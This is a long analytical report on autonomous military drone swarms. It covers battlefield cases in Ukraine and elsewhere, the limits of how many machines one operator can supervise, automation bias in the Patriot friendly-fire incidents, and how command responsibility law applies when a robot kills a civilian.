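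LUCAS is an American attack drone that costs about $35,000 and copies the design of Iran's Shahed 136. Shield AI has a Pentagon contract to install its Hivemind software on the drone, according to Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone*. The company says that groups of LUCAS drones will coordinate and manoeuvre without human intervention, while a single operator controls any decision to strike. It expected to take part in a demonstration in the autumn of 2026 but did not say how many drones would be involved, and the Pentagon office in charge did not answer questions about the timetable. The contract is good evidence that the Pentagon wants this capability, but not that the drones have it.

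Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, an official on the Pentagon's Orchestrator software programme, said in a prepared statement carried by Newsroom America that the work is building capabilities that "cut operator workload". But the Pentagon's November announcement about the software also gives no measurement of workload and no number of vehicles.

Lockheed Martin demonstrated a defensive system called CARI at the T-REX exercise in September 2026, according to Mediafax. CARI sends up a group of drones that form a three-dimensional barrier in front of an attacking swarm and adjust their formation when the attackers change course. Lockheed says the formation held even when some drones temporarily lost their connection.

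This is closer to self-coordination than anything the Maryland drones did, because the group had to respond as a whole to something that kept changing. The case for leaving a person out of each decision is also stronger in defence, since there may be no time to ask and the intended targets are other drones. But Mediafax's account omits the number of drones on either side and the share of attackers stopped. A temporary loss of connection is also an easier test than the loss of a drone, which leaves a permanent hole in the barrier.

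### Swarms in combat

There is little evidence for the common claim that Israel used the first combat swarm, in Gaza in 2021. Israeli forces used drones to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, according to The Straits Times, but it is unclear how the drones communicated with one another. Without that information, or a count of the drones, nobody outside the Israeli military can tell whether the drones coordinated themselves or several pilots flew them according to one plan.

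Russia's V2U attack drones use wing colours to coordinate. Each drone in a group has a different colour. A red drone might be assigned the most important target, an orange one the next, and so on. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. Because the drones pass on tasks by sight, this part of their coordination should be hard to jam. But a drone that loses sight of the one in front may act out of turn, and the drones behind may follow its mistake. It is not clear how much a person decides once the group is in the air.

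Sharing out targets in this way isn't new. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can divide targets among the missiles in a salvo, so that the first takes the highest-priority target and the second takes the next. Few people called such a salvo a swarm. The V2U adds the ability to detect a miss and respond to it.

In Ukraine, the best-documented small team comes from the company Swarmer. The team reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one scout drone and two bombers under one operator. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. This is fully a machine team, because the drones have different roles and no person steers the bombers. But three drones need little coordination. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25.

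Pasika is a Ukrainian system that flies drones to an area and keeps them circling until the operator orders a strike. A soldier who uses it said it helped to stop massed assaults. His view is worth more than the maker's because he depends on the system in battle. But he gave no figures, so it is impossible to say how many drones took part or how many hit anything.

Some much larger attacks resemble swarms, but the number of drones alone is weak evidence of one. On 13 March 2026 Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, which reached targets 20 kilometres deep and let Ukrainian troops advance quickly. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. That is possible, but pilots could also have flown one drone after another for hours, and the commentators could not easily have seen how the drones were controlled.

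Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers, raises the same problem. It used 117 partially autonomous drones, and RUSI calls it "swarm-like" because of their machine vision and autopilot software. Both technologies can help a drone that has no contact with any other, so an attack can be large, well planned and partly automatic without the machines cooperating.

RUSI analyst Robert Tollast wrote in 2026 that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He prefers to call current technology "single operator, multi-platform", which conveys that fewer people are needed without implying that the machines make decisions together. That label fits Pasika and the Maryland demonstration well, and it would spare buyers some confusion.

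### What Ukraine is buying in large numbers

The most widespread autonomy in Ukraine is in single drones. Germany is paying for a $100 million contract to fit about 50,000 Ukrainian Shrike drones with Auterion's equipment, according to *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*. The operator flies the drone by hand to the combat area, picks a target up to 800 metres away and flips a switch. The drone then finishes the attack by itself, even if it loses its radio link. The Ukrainian army began receiving these drones in mid-July 2026.

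The equipment raises the price of a Shrike from about $400 to nearly $2,000. An army will pay that if jamming is ruining enough of its attacks, because four cheap drones that lose contact before reaching the target may be worth less than one that doesn't. Coordination between drones instead solves the shortage of operators, but it adds radio links that the enemy can jam. Ukraine's choice is therefore understandable. A software update could still let one operator control several Shrikes.

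Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says drones with his company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, including hundreds in which AI helped identify the target. A representative of the Ukrainian forces could not comment. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that these drones were acting autonomously but one at a time. Earlier that year, The Straits Times had suggested that Auterion's swarm software, which lets one drone take over a lost drone's target, might already be in use in Ukraine. Bloomberg's report makes that look unlikely, at least up to August.

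### Assaults by robots alone

Ukrainian units have also attacked with ground robots and flying drones without sending in infantry. The Khartiia brigade of the National Guard announced the first such attack in December 2024, near Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region. In July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the same region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Both accounts come mainly from the brigades, which had an interest in advertising their success.

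The assaults were carried out "by robots alone" only in the sense that no soldiers crossed the open ground. Soldiers steered the robots remotely, using video from the robots and from drones overhead to decide where to go and when to attack. The assaults were impressive examples of remote control, with many people and machines following a common plan, but they are not evidence that a group of robots can organise an attack.

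Reports of later attacks also suggest that the robots depended on human operators. 24 Kanal named jamming as the main obstacle to larger robot assaults, and jamming would matter much less if the robots could manage without their operators. Even if the unconfirmed attack near Lyman happened, its 28 robots might have needed at least 28 drivers, besides the crews of any drones scouting ahead.

The remotely controlled robots in Ukraine's assaults protect the attacking soldiers while leaving the decision to shoot with people. In this respect remote control is a safeguard, though it disappoints enthusiasts for swarms. In the July 2025 surrender, somebody watching the video could see that the Russians were giving up and hold fire, without relying on software to recognise a surrender.

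### Which of these were swarms?

The table sets the main cases side by side. "Not clear" means that the public accounts don't settle the point.

| Case | Machines and task | Machines decided | A person decided | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, final trial (2021) | Number not clear; missions in a mock town | How to carry out a tactic | Which tactic to use | The agency that ran it |
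| British trial (2026) | 8; tasks such as reconnaissance | Not clear | The group's task | The laboratory that ran it |
| Camp Blanding (2026) | 3 or 4; strike on inflatable tanks | Route, formation, final approach | Objectives and permission to strike | The Pentagon and the maker |
| Maryland (2026) | 5; mock strike on a tank | Final 200 metres of flight | Each drone's aim point and the attack | A reporter who watched |
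| ALMA (2026) | 1; strike on a vehicle | Target and route | Limits of the mission and the start | The developers |
| LUCAS with Hivemind | Number not clear; attack | Movement as a group (planned) | Every strike (planned) | The maker |
| CARI (2026) | Number not clear; blocking a swarm | Changes of formation | Not clear | The maker |
| Gaza (2021) | Number not clear; finding rocket crews | Not clear | Not clear | The press |
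| V2U | Number not clear; attack | Taking over a missed target | Not clear | The press |
| Swarmer (2025) | 3; bombing | The bombers' attack | The target | The maker and the press |
| Pasika | Number not clear; stopping assaults | Route and circling | Targets and the order to strike | The maker and a user |
| Robot assaults (2024–25) | Varied; attacks on positions | Little or nothing | Steering and firing | The brigades |

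None of these cases clearly meets Bates and Quick's strict definition, which requires the group to adapt as a whole and survive the loss of any member. The V2U doesn't meet it because one drone's error can mislead the drones behind it. The group at Camp Blanding had a leader, and no account shows what would have happened without it. CARI comes closest based on its maker's description, but no independent source has confirmed this, and handling a brief loss of contact doesn't show that the group can survive the loss of a drone.

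Several cases probably meet the looser definition, which requires only that a person command the group as one unit and that the machines coordinate among themselves. OFFSET and CARI qualify if their sponsors' accounts are accurate, and the British drones very likely do too. Swarmer's trio is borderline because the operator uses the scout separately. The Maryland drones received one command but had almost nothing to coordinate. The ALMA drone does not qualify because it was alone, and the robot assaults do not because people steered the machines.

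A supplier could settle the matter in a trial by letting an outside observer switch off one drone in mid-flight, without warning, and then cut the link to the operator. With five quadcopters, this test would cost little more than the chalk demonstration did.

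## How many machines can one person supervise?

Three operators ran the 20 drones in Britain's 2021 demonstration, and one operator launched all five drones in Maryland. Neither figure shows the most machines a person could have supervised, because nobody kept adding drones until the operators failed. Engineers call this maximum the fan-out and estimate it with a simple formula.

### Neglect time and interaction time

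Neglect time is how long a machine works well unattended. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes, including the time the operator spends thinking. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich combine the two:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can search a street for 120 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 15 seconds. While the robot works, the operator can instruct eight others in turn and return to the first just as it stops. The operator can therefore supervise 120/15 + 1 = 9 robots, a number called the fan-out.

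A higher fan-out doesn't always mean the team gets more done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the search robot moved at half speed, its neglect time would double to 240 seconds and fan-out would rise from nine to 17, but the 17 slower robots would cover slightly less ground than nine at full speed.

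Interaction time is the harder quantity to measure, because an observer can't tell whether an operator looking at a screen is thinking about a robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many of them one person could run, and calculated the interaction effort from those figures.

The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. But two may stop together, so that one waits while the operator helps the other. A robot may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it has stopped, or hasn't yet understood why. If these delays average 15 seconds per intervention, adding them to the interaction time reduces fan-out to 120/(15 + 15) + 1 = 5.

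Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found in a simulation that accounting for the time drones spend waiting for their operator cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that left only the exceptions to the operator, much as a person on the loop would work, capacity was 36% lower than the formula without delays predicted. More automation reduces the number of interventions, but the operator has to work out what has been happening before each one.

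Goodrich has since helped revise his formula. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator thinks it can. In the example, an operator who trusts the robot for only 60 of its 120 seconds will return to it early, and the original formula gives 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots instead of 9. In tests with people, the two most common models overestimated fan-out, and the overestimate grew with the gap between the robots' ability and the operators' estimate of it. A manufacturer's figure based on the robot alone is therefore an upper limit. An operator who trusts a robot too much creates a different problem, because the robot will fail unattended.

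### Why a swarm escapes the formula

All these calculations are for machines that each need their own instructions. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation on fan-out, criticises the older models for covering only one-to-one interaction. A person commands a swarm as one unit, so giving an order to search a district may take 15 seconds whether the swarm has ten drones or a hundred. In an account from Oregon State University, roboticist Julie Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback calling a play.

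Even when one person supervises a swarm as a whole, some problems still concern a single machine. Suppose each of a hundred drones needs 15 seconds of individual help once every 20 minutes. That makes 1,500 seconds of work every 1,200 seconds, so the supervisor can't keep up, even without giving the swarm any orders. If each drone needs help only once an hour, the same work takes about 42% of the supervisor's time. One person can therefore supervise a large swarm only if the drones seldom need individual help or other people provide it.

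The supervisor also sees less of each machine. A map may show that the swarm has searched 80% of a district without showing that one drone's camera was pointing into the sun. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that heat maps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need to examine individual machines to diagnose faults. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes what operators see as "already filtered, fused, scored and prioritised". Somebody chose those filters beforehand, and the supervisor can't question details that the software leaves off the screen.

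Even a supervisor who sees a problem may not know when to act. Some swarms reach a new goal sooner if the operator waits before giving it, perhaps because an immediate command arrives while the machines are still moving into position for the old one. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* calls this effect "neglect benevolence". An order to stop shooting should still be given immediately, because the effect concerns how efficiently a swarm can be redirected.

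### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known field test of group command took place in November 2021, at the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

The commander worked in an upstairs room with a virtual reality headset and could not see the robots directly. Before each mission the team prepared a plan in phases, which the commander launched and then added to with further orders. To have a building inspected, for example, the commander could select it and let software pick suitable vehicles nearby. The robots found their own routes and avoided obstacles, and charged drones could replace those with low batteries.

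On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander had 91 real vehicles and launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles. In total, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all at once, and at least 12 of them were simulated. This was still a much larger group than any recent swarm whose size is public.

Adams and colleagues recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these measurements into a workload estimate from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates showed overload, which is 3.1%, though the paper reports 3.19%.

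Despite that low average, 16% of the estimates showed overload while the visitors watched. The longest period of continuous overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders to simulated vehicles. The number of machines was not the main difficulty then. One commander recalled another failure in which the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." A supervisor who copes comfortably for two hours may be overloaded in the few minutes when something goes wrong, which is when an armed swarm would most need supervising.

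The commanders' complaints also support the point about group command. Both said their workload rose when they had to choose vehicles one by one. On one shift, the software couldn't reliably separate real drones from simulated ones, so a commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing a mistake might endanger people in the launch area. The commander was again handling machines individually, as in the fan-out formula.

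It is uncertain how far the result applies to soldiers. The study had only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual part of the workload from a model of a person supervising one large drone. This is a serious gap because watching many objects was central to the job. The noise meter also often failed. On five shifts it gave good readings only 22% of the time, and the researchers replaced the bad ones with random values around the average.

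The targets were also easier to identify than real ones. Coded tags, similar to QR codes, stood for civilians, enemies and bombs, and the software looked up each code in a table. Nobody had to decide whether a man carrying a long object was a soldier or a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects would bring more errors and might increase the commander's workload.

The "single human" also had plenty of help from people who changed batteries, watched for accidents, relayed messages and ran the software that assigned vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper from an OFFSET swarm team, lists five human roles: commander, operator, health engineer, field operations officer and field support. In that team, the commander did not directly command the swarm. The operator turned the mission plan into tactics, and the health engineer monitored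 the network and each robot's condition.

The study is good evidence that a well-trained person with a crew can send a very large group of robots on a search. However, it measured the commander's workload but not how well the commander judged targets, and someone who approved every proposal without looking would have a low workload.

### When the size of the swarm changes

Swarms in combat will lose machines and receive replacements. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 participants online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

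When the number of drones rose slightly, people tended to find the new number no harder to watch, or even easier, than if they had been watching it all along. When the number fell slightly, they tended to find the smaller group as hard to watch or harder. The effort of watching the larger group seemed to linger, so a supervisor who has just lost two of 20 drones may get no immediate relief.

When the number of drones changed by eight or more, these differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change resets the operator's mind. That is possible, but they had predicted that bigger changes would affect workload more, and the reverse happened. They also suggest that designers could deliberately use large changes to clear the lingering effort. This seems risky on such slight evidence, particularly as participants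 described large increases as stressful.

Hunt and colleagues point out that software can easily report a missing drone by itself, and they expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Their experiment is most useful as a warning against testing supervisors only with swarms of constant size. They also consider fan-out too dependent on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour for any universal number to be practical.

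### Twenty targets in a minute

In an armed swarm, the supervisor's workload depends more on the number of decisions than on the number of machines. Suppose a swarm proposes 20 engagements in a minute, and the supervisor needs ten seconds for each one to look at the picture, compare it with the map and search for civilians nearby. The supervisor has time to check only six, whether the proposals came from 20 drones or 200.

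If the supervisor is in the loop, the other 14 proposals wait. If proposals keep arriving at that rate, 70 will be waiting after five minutes, and the last of them won't be checked for nearly another 12 minutes. By then the vehicle in the picture may have moved. If the supervisor is on the loop and has only that minute to veto attacks, the swarm carries out 14 that nobody has examined. If one of the 20 targets is a school bus, a supervisor who picks six proposals at random has a 70% chance of missing it.

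Dividing the minute equally would give each target three seconds, enough to click a button but hardly enough to notice a child in the back of a truck. Even ten seconds per check may be optimistic, because the supervisor also has to find each new target on the map and understand its surroundings, so Cummings and Mitchell's waiting times apply here too. If that adds five seconds to each check, the supervisor can make only four checks in the minute instead of six.

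Software could rank the proposals and show the supervisor the most doubtful ones first. This would help with blurred pictures and unfamiliar vehicles. It would help much less with an error like the one in the Swarm Forge trial, when drones proposed attacking civilian pickups, if the software had classified the pickups as military with high confidence. Such a proposal would rank low and could go through while the supervisor spent the minute on six uncertain cases.

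The Pentagon's directive assumes that operators of supervised weapons can intervene in time. A stop button makes this mechanically possible and may stop all 20 attacks at once, but the supervisor must first find a reason to press it.

### Automation bias and the Patriot

Even a supervisor with enough time may approve a bad target because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's judgment when other evidence should raise doubts. People may act on a wrong suggestion, or miss a danger because the computer didn't flag it.

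The standard examples are two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving the Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The crew received no friendly identification signal from the aircraft, believed they were under attack, and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

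Automation bias was one of several causes. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss thought the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The board also blamed broad criteria for classifying missiles, the battery's poor links to the wider air picture, and training that neglected false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operators had learned in training to trust the software. The crew's decision to fire is easy to understand under those conditions, because the software was usually right and waiting for more evidence could have got them killed if it was right again.

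When real threats are rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the software is usually right. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every enemy missile, and the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If it also recognises the real missile, it will raise two alarms on average, one of them false. An operator who knows that the software classifies 99.9% of friendly aircraft correctly may trust an alarm almost completely, even though it has only a one in two chance of being genuine. A swarm searching a city for a few military vehicles among thousands of civilian ones would have the same problem.

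The Tornado's crew died even though soldiers made the decision to fire, so keeping a person in the loop was not enough. Those soldiers had only one urgent track to judge. A supervisor who must judge 20 in a minute, as in the veto calculation, has even more reason to let the software decide. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the controls.

### What the remedies would cost

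An army could slow the swarm down. If the software released no more than six proposals a minute, the supervisor could check all 20 in 3 minutes 20 seconds. The Tornado case supports doing this, because the British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire. The delay would do little harm when the targets are parked vehicles or a supply depot, but it might cause the army to lose its position in a massed assault, where the case for an armed swarm is strongest.

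Approving targets as a group preserves more of the swarm's speed. The supervisor could study a column of 20 tanks for a minute and approve the attack once, instead of checking each tank for three seconds. This is reasonable when the vehicles are clearly military, close together and far from civilians. But the supervisor may miss an ambulance in the column, or one may join it after the approval. The approval should therefore lapse when the column splits up or other vehicles mix with it. Under this rule, the swarm could strike a formation quickly but would need new approval to pursue the survivors.

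Narrower missions reduce the number of proposals. A swarm might attack only one type of vehicle, for ten minutes, inside an area that scouts have just checked for civilians. Ordinary software can enforce the time limit and the boundary, so this is the cheapest remedy to build. It also reduces the harm automation bias can do, because there are fewer civilian vehicles for the software to misidentify. But the army loses the chance to exploit surprises. A valuable target just outside the boundary would be safe, and an enemy who worked out where the boundary was could stay beyond it. The Pentagon wants swarms to find targets as well as destroy them, and a very narrow mission limits how many they can find.

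More supervisors would let the army keep both the speed and the wide mission. The 20 proposals would need four supervisors, since three could check only 18 targets a minute. But the work does not divide perfectly. On the last OFFSET shift, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, two commanders split the town between them. One found that the workload fell, but the other found that it rose because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused something near the boundary. Neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. Four supervisors would also need a reliable way to divide the targets, so that nobody assumed a colleague had checked the school bus.

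Even so, adding supervisors weakens the military case for swarms less than it might seem. Compared with one operator per drone, four supervisors for 200 drones would still save 196 operators, not counting ground crew. For an army that needs both speed and freedom to search, that seems better than pretending one person can check everything. But the saving depends on how often the drones propose attacks. If each drone proposed one target a minute, checking them all would take 34 people.

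## Who answers in law when a delegated task ends in unlawful harm?

A supervisor with too many targets can still check some of them, but one who has lost contact with the machines can't check any. If a machine then kills a civilian, a court may have to decide whether a person committed a crime and whether a state broke its obligations. The two questions need different evidence, and a state can be responsible for a death that no individual could be convicted of causing.

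### A shooting at the depot

Suppose the damaged chemical depot from the earlier example is in a town that the commander's army has just captured, and fighting continues nearby. The commander sends the survey robots A, B and C with an armed escort robot, D, to protect them from enemy soldiers. D may fire without human approval at anyone near a survey robot whom its software classifies as an enemy soldier. When A stops transmitting, the group reassigns the hall to B, and D follows B inside. The steel walls cut D's link to the operator.

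In the hall, a civilian maintenance worker is repairing a leaking valve. He wears a sealed suit and a respirator and carries a long wrench. Nearly all the people in protective suits in D's training pictures were soldiers, so the software gives him a 93% score as an enemy soldier, above the 90% threshold for firing. D shoots him dead, and the operator learns of it eleven minutes later, when D comes out of the hall.

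The commander ordered a survey, but the rules of attack still apply. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of these rules, applies them to violence "whether in offence or in defence" (text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs). An escort that shoots to protect other machines is therefore attacking. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't give a percentage, so whoever set the threshold at 90% decided how much doubt would still allow D to fire.

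D aimed at the worker, so his death resulted from an attack on a civilian and isn't the incidental harm that the rule of proportionality sometimes permits. But nobody wanted to attack a civilian, which makes it hard to hold anyone criminally liable.

### What command responsibility requires

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces modern command responsibility to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The tribunal held him liable for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops, so a commander could now be guilty of crimes he had not ordered.

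Article 86 of Additional Protocol I made command responsibility a treaty rule. A subordinate's breach of the law does not absolve superiors who knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that the subordinate was committing the breach or was going to, and who failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to make their forces aware of the rules, prevent and suppress breaches, report them, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. According to *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, command responsibility also binds states outside the treaty because it has become customary law in both international and internal conflicts.

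The Čelebići judgment of 1998, from the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, broke the doctrine into three elements:

- **Relationship:** the accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime and had effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish it.
- **Knowledge:** the accused knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit the crime or had done so.
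- **Failure to act:** the accused did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the subordinate.

The case concerned a Bosnian prison camp where guards killed and tortured detainees. The judges held superiors responsible based on their actual power over the guards, whatever their standing. They convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a more senior figure, because the prosecution hadn't proved that he had command authority over the camp.

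Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has similar elements, but its knowledge element extends to a military commander who "should have known" of the crimes. It also requires that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) treats causality as a separate element.

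### Is the robot a subordinate?

Prosecuting the depot's commander would be difficult from the start because command responsibility requires that someone else committed a crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report arguing against fully autonomous weapons, points out that a robot can perform the act but cannot form the intention. D therefore committed no crime for which its commander could answer.

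A prosecutor could try to avoid this by relying on Article 86, which refers to a subordinate's "breach" rather than a crime, because a breach might not require a guilty mind. But Article 87 describes those under a commander's authority as members of the armed forces and "other persons", and D is neither. The argument is not available at the ICC, because Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires crimes that the court can try.

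Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to treat such systems as "digital subordinates". They concede that a machine has no intent and that only people could be punished. Judges would then convict a commander for failing to prevent a crime that no one had committed. That would be a large change to make by interpretation, since criminal courts are supposed to read offences narrowly.

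The doctrine works normally if a human subordinate used the robot to commit a crime. If the operator had deliberately told D to shoot anyone in the building, the operator would be the guilty subordinate, and the commander could be liable for knowing about it and doing nothing. A commander's exposure to liability therefore depends partly on whether there is a person between the commander and the machine, and one purpose of a supervised swarm is to reduce the number of such people.

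### Control without contact

Even if a court accepted D as a subordinate, it would have to find that the commander had effective control, and nobody could have stopped D when it fired. Human Rights Watch argues that command responsibility does not cover acts committed while the commander lacks effective control, for example because communications are broken.

That is true of the moment of the shot, but the commander had a great deal of control an hour earlier. The commander could have left D outside, confined it to the yard or ordered the operator to set its weapon to lock whenever the link failed. A working lock would have stopped D, while a human sentry might have ignored an equivalent order. In this respect commanders have more power over a machine than over a soldier, if they use it before the machine leaves. But courts developed the effective control test for human subordinates, and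 none has yet decided how it applies to a commander who could limit a machine only in advance.

### A machine that gives no warning

Soldiers who are likely to commit crimes often give warning signs. They may threaten prisoners, or their unit may have looted the last village. D had given no such signs. It had completed nine surveys without firing, and none had involved a civilian in a protective suit.

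Whether this protects the commander from liability depends on which standard of knowledge applies. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, explain that in the Blaškić case the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges refused to read "had reason to know" as "should have known". They rejected negligence as a basis for liability and required that information giving notice of offences was actually available to the superior. Knowing about just any risk, however low, was not enough, so under that standard D's commander would not be liable merely for knowing that an armed robot could misidentify somebody.

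The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader. A prosecutor could argue that a competent commander would have asked whether D could recognise civilians in a chemical depot, where protective suits are normal working clothes. Scharf and Bazzy say commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and may not rely only on assurances from below. But they are too quick to describe "should have known" as the general rule for commanders, because the tribunal in Blaškić rejected it under its own statute. The same commander could therefore be liable under the ICC's standard but not under the older one.

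Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot only or about every robot with the same programming. For machines with identical software and sensors, the sensible answer is all of them. If D can't distinguish a suited worker from a soldier, its copies can't either, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence about the rest of the army. After the first shooting, the commander would have clear information about the whole fleet. The difficulty is that until then, the robots could repeat the same error without anyone having a duty to stop them.

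### Reasonable measures and the Bemba appeal

The leading case on what a distant commander must do is Jean-Pierre Bemba's. Bemba was a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The ICC convicted him under Article 28 in 2016, but its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two.

The majority held that a commander must do what is necessary and reasonable in the circumstances, but does not have to take every conceivable measure. Judges must consider what the commander could realistically have done at the time, and may not compare the crimes with a list of steps that look useful in hindsight. In the majority's view, the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for Bemba to investigate troops in another country.

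This ruling helps D's commander less than it seems to, though the commander would certainly cite it, since a robot behind steel walls is at least as hard to reach as a militia across a border. Bemba's difficulties came from distance and from having to work with foreign authorities. D's isolation was a predictable effect of sending a radio-controlled machine into a steel building, and the commander could have prepared for it with one setting. Even without hindsight, a judge could call that setting a reasonable measure. The defence would be much stronger if the lock had a serious drawback, for example if enemy soldiers had destroyed the last two survey teams after jamming their escorts.

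The duty to punish makes no sense for D, a machine that can't suffer or learn a lesson from a sentence. The commander still has a duty to repress and report after the shooting, and can meet it by grounding every robot with the same software, preserving the records and informing the authorities. A commander who sends the fleet out again the next morning will find it very hard to claim ignorance if a second worker dies. Even then, command responsibility would lack a guilty subordinate, so prosecutors would do better to charge the commander directly.

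### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Direct charges don't depend on the robot being guilty. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* lists several ways a person can be responsible for an international crime, including committing it, instigating it and helping someone else commit it. A commander who sent D into the hall to kill the workers would be guilty of murder, much as if the commander had used a rifle.

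At the depot, no one had that purpose. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The commander expected that if D killed anyone, it would kill enemy soldiers.

Lawyers disagree over whether a person can be convicted of a war crime for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians "wilfully" is a grave breach and therefore a war crime, and the Yugoslavia tribunal read "wilfully" as including recklessness. Crootof's *War Torts*, a law article about accountability for autonomous weapons, reports that where no text specified the mental element, courts have convicted people only if they acted intentionally or recklessly. ICC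 judges have read Article 30 of the Rome Statute more strictly, requiring something close to certainty that the consequence would follow.

The difference could decide the case. Suppose tests had shown that D mistakes one suited civilian in 20 for a soldier, and the commander had read the results. A single meeting in the hall would then carry a 5% risk of a wrongful shot, which is far from certainty, so the stricter reading would lead to an acquittal. If recklessness is enough, the prosecution has a good case, particularly as locking the weapon would have had little downside.

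The strict reading becomes stranger if the commander uses D repeatedly. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shot in 60 such meetings is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The commander would be almost sure that D will kill a civilian, without knowing which one or on what day. It is still unclear whether this knowledge satisfies the law, because the crime in the Rome Statute is intentionally directing attacks against civilians, and the commander could reply that D's orders were always to attack soldiers.

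Scharf and Bazzy describe a real strike in which the human decision is much easier to find. In late 2023, according to press accounts they cite, Israeli forces used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy use the strike to show how AI complicates accountability, but it arguably shows the opposite. The warnings gave the officers the knowledge that a prosecutor would need to prove. A court would still have to decide whether the expected harm was excessive, but it could do so without examining the software.

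### The operator and the developer

The operator at the depot chose an escort setting from a menu and had no picture from the hall. That might have been careless, but carelessness by the person who carries out an act is generally not a war crime. National law can be stricter. Many countries punish negligent killing, and military codes punish neglect of duty. Article 86 refers to "penal or disciplinary responsibility". Anyone at the depot who is tried is more likely to face a court martial at home than a tribunal in The Hague.

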